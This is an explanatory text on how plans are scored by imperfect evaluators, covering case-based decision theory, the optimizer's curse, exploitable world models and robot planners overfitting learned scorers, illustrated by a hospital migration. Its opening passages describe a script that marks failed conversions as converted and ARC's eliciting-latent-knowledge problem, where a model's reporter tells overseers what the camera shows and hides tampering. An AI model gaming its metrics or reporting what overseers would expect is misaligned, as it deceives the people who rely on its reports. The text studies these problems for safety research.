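Suppose the hospital's goal image is a dashboard on which every record has a green mark. One plan converts all the records. Another uses a script that marks a record as converted even when the conversion fails. If both dashboards are entirely green, the plans tie. If the first plan leaves three yellow warnings for staff to check, the second scores higher because its dashboard is closer to the goal image. The model may have predicted the second plan's dashboard accurately, so this differs from a plan that scores well because of an error in the model.

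The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, made this problem central to a research program. ARC's *Eliciting latent knowledge* considers a model that predicts what cameras will show after a sequence of actions. Some sequences tamper with the cameras, so the predicted video shows happy people no matter what is happening. The model may represent the tampering internally, because predicting the video requires that information, but a person who sees only the video can't tell. The problem is how to train the model to report such facts.

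*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines a latent fact as one that the questioner cannot observe, whether or not the model can. This is a different sense of "latent" from the one in "latent representation". At the hospital, the failed conversions are latent for a manager who sees only the dashboard, but an agent that has read the script may be able to observe them.

Getting a model to report what it represents is difficult. In ARC's standard example, a diamond is in a vault, and a thief may steal it and hack the camera so that it still appears to be there. ARC's *ELK prize results* compares two ways a trained question-answerer might work. A *direct translator* reports what the model represents about the diamond, while a *human simulator* gives the answer a person would reach from the video. If the video looks the same whether the diamond is in the vault or stolen,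 the human simulator answers "the diamond is safe" in both cases. If people write the training answers after watching the videos, a human simulator fits those answers at least as well as a direct translator does.

One proposal in the contest was to reward question-answerers whose answers are sensitive to what is actually happening. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a later approach, which tries to distinguish predictions in which the diamond really stays in the vault from those in which someone makes it appear to stay. It looks for differences in how the model arrives at the same predicted image.

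More observations can help in a particular case. If the hospital compares a random sample of converted records with the originals, the honest and dishonest plans no longer produce the same evidence. But a script that also altered the originals would pass that check, so each new observation only narrows the set of bad outcomes that look good.

Compression can make the problem worse. If the objective counts only green marks, a record that was converted has the same value as one that was only marked as converted, so a value-equivalent model can merge the two. If it does, querying the model cannot recover which records failed.

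## Judging plans by past results

If results from similar plans are available, an evaluator can use them to judge a new plan without needing a model to simulate the future or predict an image. The hospital may be unable to list the ways a weekend switch could go wrong, but it can ask other hospitals what happened when they tried one.

### Scoring a plan by similar cases

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1995), in *Case-Based Decision Theory*, turned this kind of reasoning into a formula. A *case* consists of a problem somebody faced, the act they chose and the result. The evaluator judges how similar each past problem $q$ is to the current problem $p$, on a scale from 0 to 1. The score of an act $a$ is then

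$$U(a) = \sum_{(q,a,r)\in M} s(p,q)\,u(r)$$

where $M$ is the evaluator's memory, $s(p,q)$ is the similarity and $u(r)$ is the value of the result. The sum covers only the cases in which somebody chose $a$. Suppose the hospital knows of three earlier migrations:

| Past migration | Plan used | Similarity | Value of result | Similarity × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hospital | weekend switch | 0.9 | 5 | 4.5 |
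| Second hospital | weekend switch | 0.6 | 4 | 2.4 |
| Third hospital | ward by ward | 0.7 | 8 | 5.6 |

Plan A, the weekend switch, scores 6.9, and plan B, the ward-by-ward move, scores 5.6. A variant of the theory divides each sum by the total similarity of the cases in it:

$$V(a) = \frac{\sum s(p,q)\,u(r)}{\sum s(p,q)}$$

Plan A now scores 6.9 / 1.5 = 4.6 and plan B scores 8, so the ranking reverses.

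The sum increases with the number of past cases even when those cases are mediocre, so ten more mediocre weekend switches would put plan A even further ahead. The average doesn't account for the amount of evidence, so plan B would still score 8 if the third hospital had a similarity of only 0.01. For a single choice between two plans, the average seems better because it at least estimates how well each plan will turn out.

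*Case-Based Optimization* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1996) allows cases from outside the evaluator's own experience, including stories that other people tell and even hypothetical cases. It also describes a version that accounts for similarity between acts. In that version, a plan to switch one building at a time would get a score from all three migrations, even though nobody has tried it. An evaluator would usually need this version for an agent's written plans, because they rarely match earlier ones exactly.

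### When an untried plan looks better

In the basic theory, a plan with no cases scores 0. That makes 0 the dividing line between satisfactory and unsatisfactory results, and the evaluator can move the line by subtracting an *aspiration level* $H$ from every value:

$$U(a) = \sum_{(q,a,r)\in M} s(p,q)\,[u(r) - H]$$

| Aspiration level | Plan A | Plan B | Any untried plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.9 | 5.6 | 0 |
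| 6 | −2.1 | 1.4 | 0 |
| 9 | −6.6 | −0.7 | 0 |

With an aspiration level $H$ of 9, both known plans are disappointing and the evaluator picks something new. The level also affects the order of the known plans, because plan A's past cases have more total similarity to the current one, so its score falls faster as $H$ rises. Plan A is ahead only if $H$ is below about 1.6. With the averaged formula, raising $H$ lowers both scores equally, so it affects only whether the evaluator tries something new.

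An agent that faces the same choice repeatedly can adjust its aspiration level as it learns. Suppose one option always yields 5 and another always yields 8. An agent that starts with a level of 3 and tries the first option is satisfied, so it never tries the second. In Gilboa and Schmeidler's remedy, the agent keeps moving its level towards the best average result so far but, at longer and longer intervals, raises it above that average. If the level rises to 6, every past result of 5 counts as −1, so the agent tries the other option.

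Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that an agent using this rule will almost always end up choosing the option with the highest expected value, even when results are random. The proof assumes a fixed set of options whose outcome probabilities never change. An agent in that position could also estimate the probabilities from its record and use the standard method of maximizing expected value. They designed the theory for novel problems, where the proof doesn't apply.

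### An experiment with unfamiliar markets

Grosskopf, Sarin and Watson (2015), in *An Experiment on Case-Based Decision Making*, tested whether people choose this way. Their 133 students each played a monopolist who chose whether to produce 50, 100, 150 or 200 units in each of 30 unrelated markets. For every market, the students saw four past cases, one for each production level, each listing the profit and five market conditions such as wind and humidity. Symbols replaced the names of the conditions, so students could see whether the conditions in two markets matched but not what they were.

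The researchers measured similarity by the share of the five symbols that matched. In one market, the cases looked like this:

| Production | Past profit | Matching symbols | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| first case | 2,380 | 3 of 5 | 1,428 |
| 100 | 3,880 | 3 of 5 | 2,328 |
| 150 | 5,580 | 1 of 5 | 1,116 |
| fourth case | 4,240 | 1 of 5 | 848 |

The theory predicts a choice of 100, while a simpler rule, "copy the highest past profit", predicts 150. The table below covers the 72 students who could see the current market's symbols. Some learned their profit after each market and others only at the end.

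| Profits revealed | Rule | Better than chance | Over half of choices right | Over two thirds right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the end (33 students) | Case-based | 32 | 13 | 6 |
| At the end | Highest past profit | 20 | 3 | 2 |
| After each market (39 students) | Case-based | 31 | 10 | 6 |
| After each market | Highest past profit | 34 | 8 | 4 |

The theory did clearly better than the simpler rule when students had to wait for their results, and about equally well when they didn't. But even in the first group, it predicted more than half the choices for only 13 of the 33 students. The experiment is also evidence against the averaged formula as a description of how people choose. With a single case per option, the similarity cancels out of the average and leaves only the past profit, so the formula makes the same prediction as the simpler rule unless a past market has no symbols in common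 with the current one.

Case-based choices are not necessarily good ones. *Colour-coded decisions* (Radoc, 2025) describes a 2013 experiment by Ossadnik, Wilmsmann and Niemann in which case-based decision theory explained people's choices better than four other rules did. But the people who chose in a case-based way earned less than those who followed three of the other rules, one of which was to pick the option whose worst possible result was best.

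### Where similarity comes from

The hospital's ranking of the plans depends on the similarity numbers as heavily as an expected value depends on probabilities. Under the summed formula, plan B would overtake plan A if the third hospital's similarity were above about 0.86 instead of 0.7. Someone has to decide whether having the same software supplier matters more than having the same number of beds, and the theory gives no rule for deciding. Gilboa and Schmeidler discuss learning what counts as similar in a chapter of *A Theory of Case-Based Decisions*, where they admit that they have no profound results about the more interesting kinds of learning.

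Researchers can measure the weights that a person already gives to past cases. Bleichrodt, Filko and colleagues (2017), in *Making Case-Based Decision Theory Directly Observable*, asked students to choose between two property investments after seeing how other properties had performed. They varied one past return until the student had no preference, then did the same with another. If the first return had to change by 14 percentage points and the second by 7, the second case carried twice the weight.

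This method revealed a problem with the formula, which assumes that a case counts the same whatever else is in memory. In the first experiment, with 53 students, a past return on a house in the province of Limburg counted less in favor of an apartment elsewhere once the students had also seen a return on another apartment. A second experiment, with 23 students and clearer comparisons, did not show this effect. The first result seems sensible, because a loosely related case should count for less when a closer one is available. Averaging partly accounts for this, since each new case for a plan reduces the share of the others.

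A person's weights can also be wrong. Radoc had 176 people watch ten draws from a cage of balls worth £20 or nothing. Five draws were labelled blue and five yellow, but every ball came from the same cage, so the color didn't affect the odds. When yellow had won more often, people valued a blue ticket at £5.42 on average and a yellow one at £4.16. They treated the colors as different and favored the one that had won less, which is the opposite of what case-based reasoning predicts. An evaluator that learned similarity from human judgments could learn mistakes like this.

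Gilboa and Schmeidler point out that a case-based evaluator has an advantage over Bayesian methods. It has no prior that could exclude the truth, so it doesn't need realizability. However, it relies on past outcomes being recorded correctly. If a past conversion script marked failed records as converted and nobody noticed, the evaluator stores the case as a success, which raises the score of every similar plan.

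The hospital can use theories as well as past cases. HEC Paris' *Black Swans Upend Logic So We Rethought Decision Models* describes a model that combines the probabilities given by theories with the frequency of an outcome in similar cases. The model gives theories more weight if they have predicted well, and cases more weight if they closely resemble the present one.

### Testing whatever promises more

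A case-based evaluator uses one fixed way of learning from the past. In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) instead let many methods compete and judge each by whether the agent gets the rewards that method predicts. They wanted a standard of rationality for agents that can't compute everything. Suppose an agent can choose between a certain reward of 0.6 and a reward equal to the 10^100-th binary digit of π, which is 0 or 1. The sensible choice is the 0.6, but standard theory's only guidance is to work out the digit, which is probably impossible in practice.

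An agent faces an endless series of decisions, each with a reward between 0 and 1. In round $t$ it chooses an option and estimates the reward $r_t$ as $e_t$. A *hypothesis* is any procedure that outputs a recommended option and a promised reward $h_t$. The agent doesn't need to know how a hypothesis produces its recommendation, or what reward any unchosen option would have given.

The theory makes two demands. First, the agent must not overestimate its own choices in the long run, so any positive excess in

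$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(e_t - r_t)$$

must shrink to nothing as the number of rounds $T$ grows. Second, if a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing it by following its recommendation. The agent may go on rejecting it only if its record on those tests, the sum of $r_t - h_t$, falls without limit.

An agent can easily avoid overestimating its reward by always estimating 0, or avoid estimating less than a hypothesis predicts by always estimating 1. To do both, it has to estimate at least as much as any reliable hypothesis predicts, and then earn what it estimated.

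Oesterheld and colleagues construct such an agent with an auction. Every hypothesis has some wealth and bids the reward it promises, or all its wealth if that is less. The highest bidder makes the choice, pays its bid and receives the reward. The agent uses the winning bid as its estimate of the reward. Each hypothesis also gets a small allowance every round. The allowances shrink over time, but the sum each hypothesis receives grows without limit, so even one with a bad record eventually gets another chance.

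Suppose the hospital's agent installs a software update every night. One hypothesis recommends updating in stages and promises 0.6, which staged updates always achieve. Another recommends updating everything at once and promises 0.9, but doing so yields only 0.3. Both hypotheses start with a wealth of 1, and the allowance in round $n$ is $0.12/n$.

| Round | Wealth of "all at once" | Its bid | Bid of "in stages" | Agent's choice | Reward |
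|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.60 | all at once | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.60 | in stages | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.60 | in stages | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.60 | all at once | 0.3 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.60 | in stages | 0.6 |

After round 4, "all at once" can next outbid its rival in round 44, and then in about round 530. The tests never stop, but they become so rare that the agent's average reward approaches 0.6.

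In general, if the agent can efficiently identify an option in each round that is guaranteed to give at least some computable reward, its average reward will eventually match or exceed the average of those guaranteed amounts. The same holds for options whose rewards are random but have computable averages, and for options whose rewards are fixed but look random to an agent with limited computing power, such as those set by distant digits of π. The agent needs slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it tests.

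The theory also works in environments that predict the agent's choice. Suppose one option gives a reward of 0.5, and the other gives 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew the value of both options would always prefer the one it wasn't going to choose, which is a contradiction. The auction agent avoids this because it never has to value the option it doesn't take. It learns that it always gets 0 when it takes the second option, and settles on the first.

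When several such agents interact, the theory rules out much less. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that two of them can settle into almost any pattern of play that gives each more than it could guarantee itself with a fixed choice. This includes cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Many of the other possible patterns are less attractive, and the theory doesn't determine which one will emerge.

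### Claims that are too costly to check

Comparing plans often depends on a fact that the evaluator could work out in principle but not in time, such as whether a conversion script will ever corrupt a record. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) gives a method for assigning probabilities to such claims. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2017) explains the method as a market. A share in a claim is worth $1 if the claim is true and nothing otherwise, and the reasoner's probability for the claim is the price at which it will buy or sell a share.

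The reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no trading strategy that is quick to compute and limits its possible losses can make unlimited profits from it. Suppose the reasoner prices every claim of a certain kind at 50 cents, but 70% of them turn out to be true. A trader who buys them all gains 20 cents per claim on average and can do so forever. A logical inductor's prices must therefore move towards 70 cents, unless it finds a pattern that separates the true claims from the false ones. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a logical inductor learns any pattern that is quick enough to compute, often long before it could check the individual claims.

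Logical induction inspired the auction agent, but a logical inductor produces probabilities instead of choices. Oesterheld and colleagues note that choosing the plan with the highest expected value under these probabilities fails, because the agent also needs sound estimates for plans it won't choose. The same problem would affect the event values that Demski hoped to get from logical induction when they concern rejected plans.

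*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) points out that the theory also gives no useful estimate of how much computation a reasoner needs for a particular task. An evaluator with an hour to check the script therefore can't tell whether its probability is already reliable or needs much more computation.

### When a failed trial cannot be undone

The guarantees for the auction agent also don't apply to any particular round. The agent could earn nothing in its first 1,000 rounds and still meet both demands, because those rounds make up a vanishing share of an endless series. This is acceptable for nightly updates that staff can reverse, but not for a migration, because later rounds can't make up for a test that destroys the hospital's records.

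The agent also considers only the reward of the current decision. Suppose deleting the old database earns a reward of 0.9 tonight by freeing up storage, but limits every later reward to 0.2. A hypothesis that recommends the deletion and predicts 0.9 is exactly right. The later losses count against the hypotheses whose recommendations the agent follows later. Oesterheld and colleagues chose this short-sighted standard deliberately. Under it, an agent that has to protect its future options needs a separate reason to protect them, such as a penalty for losing them.

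One could treat the whole migration and its aftermath as a single round, with one reward at the end. The short-sightedness would then do no harm within the migration, but the agent would need many migrations to learn anything.

Case-based evaluation suits a single irreversible choice better, because other hospitals have already carried out the trials. However, it handles untried plans poorly. If the aspiration level is 9, every plan without cases scores 0 and beats both known plans, so an untried plan to delete the old database before testing the new one scores as well as an untried cautious plan. Counting cases from similar plans would lower the reckless plan's score, but only if somebody has recorded a failure that resembles it.

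## What happens when a planner searches against the evaluator

An evaluator can score most plans accurately and still be badly wrong about a few. If an agent drafts two plans for the hospital, the evaluator will probably score both accurately. If the agent drafts 10,000 and submits the one with the highest score, the evaluator is more likely to have overrated that plan, because overrating a plan raises its score.

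### The optimizer's curse

This happens even if the evaluator has no bias. Suppose ten migration plans are all worth 6, and each score contains a random error with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. Each score is right on average, but the highest of the ten will average about 9.1. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the *optimizer's curse* in 2006. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reproduces their figures for equally good plans whose scores have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1:

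| Number of plans | Average overrating of the top-scored plan |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |

The figure is about 2.5 for 100 plans and about 3.2 for 1,000. If errors are normally distributed, much of the overrating therefore comes from searching the first few plans. Overrating grows faster with the number of plans if large errors are more common than in a normal distribution.

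The effect holds even when errors aren't normally distributed or plans aren't equally good. The chosen plan's score is at least as high as that of the truly best plan, and its true value is no higher. Its score minus its true value is therefore at least as large as the same difference for the best plan. If the scores are unbiased, the best plan's difference averages zero, so the chosen plan's averages zero or more.

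The curse weakens when the plans' true values are further apart, because the best plan then usually ranks first on its true value rather than through error. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives figures for three plans with equally spaced true values. If the spacing equals the standard deviation of the errors, the evaluator picks the best plan 73% of the time and overrates its choice by 0.54 on average. If the spacing is twice as large, the figures are 92% and 0.21. The original article reported overrating of only 0.22 and 0.05 because of a simulation mistake.

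Errors that all the plans share also weaken it, because they cancel when the evaluator compares the scores.

If all the scores are equally noisy and nothing else distinguishes the plans, picking the highest is still the best choice, and the curse only makes that plan's score overestimate its value. The overestimate matters if the hospital is deciding whether to migrate at all. If staying with the old system is worth 7, a plan that scores 9.1 but is worth 6 looks like an improvement. When some scores are noisier than others, the curse can also lead the hospital to choose the wrong plan.

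### Shrinking the scores

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each score as noisy evidence and combine it with a prior, meaning what the evaluator would expect of such plans before scoring them. Suppose the true values of plans of this kind have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\tau$, and a plan's score $y$ has an error with standard deviation $s$. If both distributions are normal, the best estimate of the plan's value is

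$$\mu + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+s^2}\,(y-\mu)$$

This *shrinks* scores towards the mean, and noisy scores shrink the most. Suppose similar migration plans have a mean value of 5 and a standard deviation of 2. Plan B scores 7.16, and its error has a standard deviation of only 1 because many hospitals have moved ward by ward. The agent has also found an unfamiliar plan that scores 9, but its error has a standard deviation of 4.

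| Plan | Score | Share of the difference kept | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| B: ward by ward | 7.16 | 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8 | 6.7 |
| Unfamiliar plan | 9 | 4 / (4 + 16) = 0.2 | 5.8 |

Plan B now ranks first. If every score had the same error, shrinking would change the numbers but not the order.

*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) explains that when an evaluator ranks plans by their adjusted scores, the chosen plan's true value does not, on average, fall short of its adjusted score, and the choices are on average at least as good as those based on raw scores. Both results assume that the prior matches the distribution from which the true values come. People who know little tend to use a prior that is too wide, which leaves some of the overrating in place. If the prior's standard deviation were 5 instead of 2, the adjusted scores would be about 7.1 for plan B and 7.4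 for the unfamiliar plan, and the order would reverse again. Ben-Haim objects that the method requires somebody to supply these distributions.

A large archive of earlier tests can supply the prior needed to shrink noisy estimates. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues, 2025) checked estimates from 167 experiments against replications. Shrinking all the estimates by one common rule reduced the average error by 12%. Letting the strength of the prior vary between experiments reduced it by 21%, and in simulations this version was also more robust to a wrong prior. The prior corrects for selection when each experiment tests a different change, but it isn't sufficient when somebody tests the same change repeatedly and counts only the successes. An agent that resubmits one plan to a noisy evaluator until it passes does the same, so the usual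 shrinkage would not correct the passing score.

Improvements that agents find need the same scepticism. *SAGE* (2026), which uses an agent to guide a search for better prompts, measured a combined gain of 29.4% from the changes the search selected, but calls this figure optimistically biased. The noise was larger than the estimated spread of the true effects, so the correction for this bias was substantial.

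The right correction also depends on what the estimate is for, as *Valuing Winners* (2026) argues. A hospital that only has to pick a migration plan should minimize the expected loss from picking the wrong one. If it also has to justify the migration's cost, it needs an accurate value for the plan it picked as well.

### Errors that a second estimate repeats

A simpler correction, which needs no prior, is to choose a plan with one set of estimates and report its value from a second, independent set. For example, the evaluator could run 1,000 simulations of each plan to choose the winner and 1,000 new ones to value it. The lucky draws that helped the plan win don't carry over to the second set, so the new estimate is unbiased. However, the evaluator chooses with only half of its data.

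But new runs of the same simulator repeat its errors. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) show in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* that even separately trained models can share errors. They simulated assigning refugees to cities and designed the data so that no policy could produce more employment than random assignment. The standard method, which uses a predictive model to fill in what would have happened under other assignments, still estimated gains of about 60%.

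The standard safeguards don't prevent this. Bastani and her co-authors prove that false gains can be arbitrarily large even when the model is accurate on held-out data, the past assignments were random, the family of models includes the truth, and separate models choose and evaluate the policy. Modern learning methods pull their estimates towards zero where data are scarce. This causes little error on typical past cases, but a new policy can shift most of its decisions to the cases where the error is large. Both models then make the same mistake. Of 55 articles reporting such gains in *Management Science* over a decade, all but two relied on this method.

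Their preferred alternative uses only real results, from past cases in which the actual decision happened to match the new policy, and weights those cases to represent everyone. This requires knowing how likely each past decision was, and the estimate becomes very noisy when few cases match. An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025), works out which policy is most likely to pass a statistical test of improvement. That policy makes a small but well-supported change to the one that produced the data. Policies with larger expected gains are harder to confirm.

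### World models that reverse a ranking

Even without random noise or scarce data, a planner with a fixed, slightly wrong model of the world can find plans that work only in that model. In the Diplomacy games, for example, plans succeeded about twice as often in a language model's simulation as under the real rules. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) examines when a model is safe from such exploitation.

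Let $J(\pi)$ be the true value of policy $\pi$, and $\hat J(\pi)$ its value according to the model. The model is *exploitable* if there are two policies for which

$$J(\pi) > J(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad \hat J(\pi') > \hat J(\pi)$$

The model reverses the true order of at least one pair of policies. A model can avoid this if it is *trivial*, meaning it gives every policy the same value, or if it ranks every policy correctly. The paper proves that these are the only ways when the set of policies contains an open region, meaning a policy together with every small adjustment to it.

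For example, suppose a migration plan has two adjustable settings, the hours of testing and the number of technician shifts. Near the current plan, each extra hour of testing adds 3 to the true value and each extra shift adds 1. The model uses the correct figure for testing but adds 2 for each shift, so its value also rises with more of either. If the plan gains one hour of testing and loses two shifts, the true value rises by 3 − 2 = 1, but the model's value changes by 3 − 4 = −1. The model therefore scores the current plan higher, even though it is worse.

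The same construction works whenever the two directions of steepest improvement differ anywhere in the region, because some small step then improves one value and reduces the other. If they never differ, the model's ranking must match the true one. The hardest part of the proof is showing that agreement in a small region forces agreement everywhere. That step relies on the fact that a policy's value is a ratio of two polynomials in its action probabilities.

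Restricting the planner to sensible policies doesn't help, because the theorem also covers the set of all policies within a fixed margin of the best one and the set of almost deterministic policies. A short list of plans can be safe even if the model is wrong about many things. If the only candidates are plan B and plan A, the weekend switch, and the model correctly ranks B higher, the planner can't exploit the model's other errors. But no general condition is known for determining when a finite list is safe.

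### How far ahead a model can be trusted

The theorem establishes only that a reversed pair exists. The two policies might differ in value by a trillionth. The paper therefore introduces a relaxed definition, under which a model is *ε-exploitable* if it reverses some pair and both gaps are larger than $\varepsilon$:

$$J(\pi) - J(\pi') > \varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad \hat J(\pi') - \hat J(\pi) > \varepsilon$$

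Whether this can happen depends on how wrong the model is and how far ahead the planner looks. Suppose the reward at each step is between 0 and 1, and let $\delta$ be the largest error in the probability of any event one step ahead. With a discount factor of $\gamma$, the *effective horizon* is $1/(1-\gamma)$, so a factor of 0.9 gives a horizon of 10 steps. No policies can form an ε-exploiting pair if the effective horizon is at most

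$$H(\varepsilon,\delta) = \frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

With $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the safe horizon is (2 + √400) / 2 = 11 steps. Cutting the model's error $\delta$ to 0.0001 extends the horizon to 101 steps, so planning about 10 times as far ahead requires a model about 100 times as accurate. A simpler and slightly stricter rule is to keep the horizon below $\sqrt{\varepsilon/\delta}$, which gives limits of 10 and 100 steps here.

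The formula comes from a bound on the difference between the model's value for any one policy and that policy's true value. At the safe horizon this difference is at most $\varepsilon$. As with averages from simulated runs, a planner that picks the policy with the highest modeled value can therefore still lose up to $2\varepsilon$ compared with the best policy. The relaxed definition doesn't count this case as exploitation, because the model's values for the two policies are nearly equal.

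Any longer horizon is unsafe for some model with the given error, but particular models can be much better than the formula suggests. In two small examples with an effective horizon of 10, a model with an error of 0.81 reversed pairs by at most 0.66, while one with a smaller error of 0.64 reversed a pair by 4.35. The guarantee allowed reversals of more than 8 for both. The size of the error was a poor guide to the size of the reversals because it doesn't show which policies the error favors.

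### A robot that searches against learned preferences

*Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) measures the damage using simulated robots that plan against evaluators learned from preferences. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people optimize for it. A labeller compares pairs of short recordings of a robot and picks the better one in each pair. A neural network, the *scorer*, then learns to give the preferred recordings higher totals.

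The planner starts from a *cloned policy*, which imitates earlier behavior. At every step, it makes 256 noisy variations of that policy's next 20 actions and scores them. It then averages the variations, giving more weight to those with higher scores, and carries out the first action of the result. A temperature setting determines how strongly the weights favor high scores. The weights are fairly even in *gentle* search, while *hard* search puts nearly all the weight on the top-scored plans. The planner predicts the results of its actions with the true simulator, so errors in evaluating a plan could come only from the learned scorer.

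Two of the tasks used walking robots, the two-legged HalfCheetah and the one-legged Hopper. Each robot's scorer learned from 2,000 comparisons by crowd workers, who agreed with the true ranking on 73% of pairs for HalfCheetah and 64% for Hopper. In the other tasks, a robot arm had to open a drawer, slide a plate or open a window. A program labelled the pairs for these tasks with deliberate noise, and its labels matched the true ranking on 86–88% of pairs. Bakshi and Bose also labelled some drawer and plate pairs themselves without knowing the true ranking, and were right on about 97% of the pairs they could decide.

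| Task and labels | Cloned policy alone | Gentle search | Hard search | Hard search with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, crowd labels | 412 | 480 | 262 | 980 |
| Hopper, crowd labels | 502 | 468 | 356 | 396 |
| Drawer, 500 synthetic labels | 898 | 707 | 504 | 1,090 |
| Drawer, 300 human labels | 898 | 851 | 216 | 1,090 |
| Plate, 500 synthetic labels | 1,111 | 950 | 436 | 1,139 |

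The numbers are average true returns. Hard search against a learned scorer did worse than no search in every row, by up to 76%. With human labels, the drawer opened in none of 20 runs, although the cloned policy alone opened it in all 10. The last column shows that the search procedure works when the scores are right, except on Hopper. There, the robot usually fell before the episode ended, and 20 steps of lookahead didn't capture this, so the scorer doesn't explain the whole loss.

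The usual check, accuracy on pairs held out of training, did not reveal the problem. The scorers agreed with the labels on 75% to 97% of these pairs, and the scorer with the highest agreement, which was trained on human labels, did the most damage. The scorer trained on 500 synthetic drawer labels was right on 88% of held-out pairs, but its scores had a correlation of only 0.07 with the true returns of the planner's own proposals. Recorded behavior ranges from good to terrible, which makes it easy to tell apart, while the proposals were all small variations of one competent plan.

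The ties in the human labels support this explanation. The labeller could not decide 55 of the 300 drawer pairs. When Bakshi and Bose replaced all the labels with the true order, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs. It did equally well when they removed 55 pairs at random. When they removed the 55 undecided pairs instead, it never opened the drawer, even with the rest in the true order. A planner depends on the order of close pairs, which people find hardest to judge.

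The failures took two forms. With synthetic labels, the arm moved its hand into a corner that the training data didn't cover but the scorer rated highly. The scorer's estimate of the episode rose while the true return fell. With human labels, the arm pulled about 10 cm short of the handle, and the scorer's estimate fell too. Bakshi and Bose interpret this as the optimizer's curse repeated at every step, where the planner keeps choosing plans that look good briefly but no longer do when it replans.

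### How much gain a planner can certify

Bakshi and Bose also proved a limit on what any search can guarantee. Take $N$ proposals and let $w_i$ be $N$ times the weight that the planner gives to plan $i$, so every $w_i$ is 1 if it doesn't search. The *distance moved* is

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(w_i-1)^2}$$

If the planner divides its weight equally among the best $k$ plans, this equals $\sqrt{N/k-1}$. The gain is how much better the weighted plans are, on average, than the original proposals. If $\sigma_e$ is the standard deviation of the scorer's errors across the proposals, then

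$$\lvert \text{true gain} - \text{estimated gain}\rvert \le \sigma_e\, s$$

Only the spread of the errors matters, because an error shared by all plans cancels out. The worst case occurs when the scorer overrates each plan in proportion to the extra weight the planner gives it.

Suppose an agent drafts 100 variations of plan B. Their scores have a standard deviation of 2, and the errors in those scores have a standard deviation of 0.5.

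| Plans that share the weight | Distance moved | Estimated gain | Largest possible error | Guaranteed gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best 25 | 1.73 | 2.5 | 0.87 | 1.63 |
| Best 10 | 3 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Best 1 | 9.95 | 5 | 4.97 | 0.03 |

Choosing the top plan gives the highest estimate but guarantees almost nothing. With 1,000 variations, the guarantee would be even weaker, because the top score might be 6.5 above average but the largest possible error would be about 15.8.

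The estimated gain is at most the standard deviation of the scores times the distance moved. If the spread of the errors is at least as large as that of the scores, error could account for the entire estimated gain, whatever weights the planner uses. No search can then guarantee an improvement, so the safest choice is to keep the original proposals. If the error spread is smaller, the planner gets the best guarantee by ignoring plans that score below a cutoff and weighting the rest by how far they exceed it. The temperature is set so that its product with the distance moved equals $\sigma_e$.

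This is a worst-case guarantee, and errors are rarely that unfavorable. At 2,042 states where Bakshi and Bose supplied the true error spread, the cautious rule never lost. Hard search gained more on average in 10 of 13 settings but lost between 1.6 and 8 standard deviations in its worst state. A robot that plans 150 times in an episode has many chances to reach such a state. The guarantee also covers only the choice at each step. On the plate task, those choices gained on average, and the loss came from effects the 20-step plans missed.

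### Limiting search, combining scorers and adding labels

The rule requires an estimate of the error spread. A common method is to train several scorers and measure how much they disagree, but this underestimated the spread by a factor of up to 2.8, because scorers trained on the same labels make the same mistakes. Bakshi and Bose instead ranked 100 pairs of the planner's proposals and counted how many the scorer put in the same order. If that share is $c$, a standard formula for normally distributed scores estimates the correlation as $\sin(\pi(c-\tfrac12))$. With 75 pairs in the same order, the correlation is about 0.71 and the errors have about 71% of the spread of the scores. With 50, the correlation is 0 and the planner doesn't search.

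Researchers compared this *calibrated search* with other fixes. One is a *cautious ensemble*, which averages five scorers and subtracts a penalty when they disagree. Another automatically adjusts the temperature using the planner's own weights.

| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Drawer, synthetic | Drawer, human | Plate, synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned policy alone | 412 | 502 | 898 | 898 | 1,111 |
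| Hard search | 262 | 356 | 504 | 216 | 436 |
| Cautious ensemble | 295 | 374 | 801 | 261 | 406 |
| Automatic temperature | 521 | 569 | 650 | 262 | 662 |
| Calibrated search | 357 | 539 | 840 | 852 | 959 |

Calibrated search succeeded in every run on the arm, but mostly by searching very little, and with human labels it didn't search at all. It never beat the cloned policy on the arm tasks, so a designer with only these scorers would have done better to leave the planner out on those tasks.

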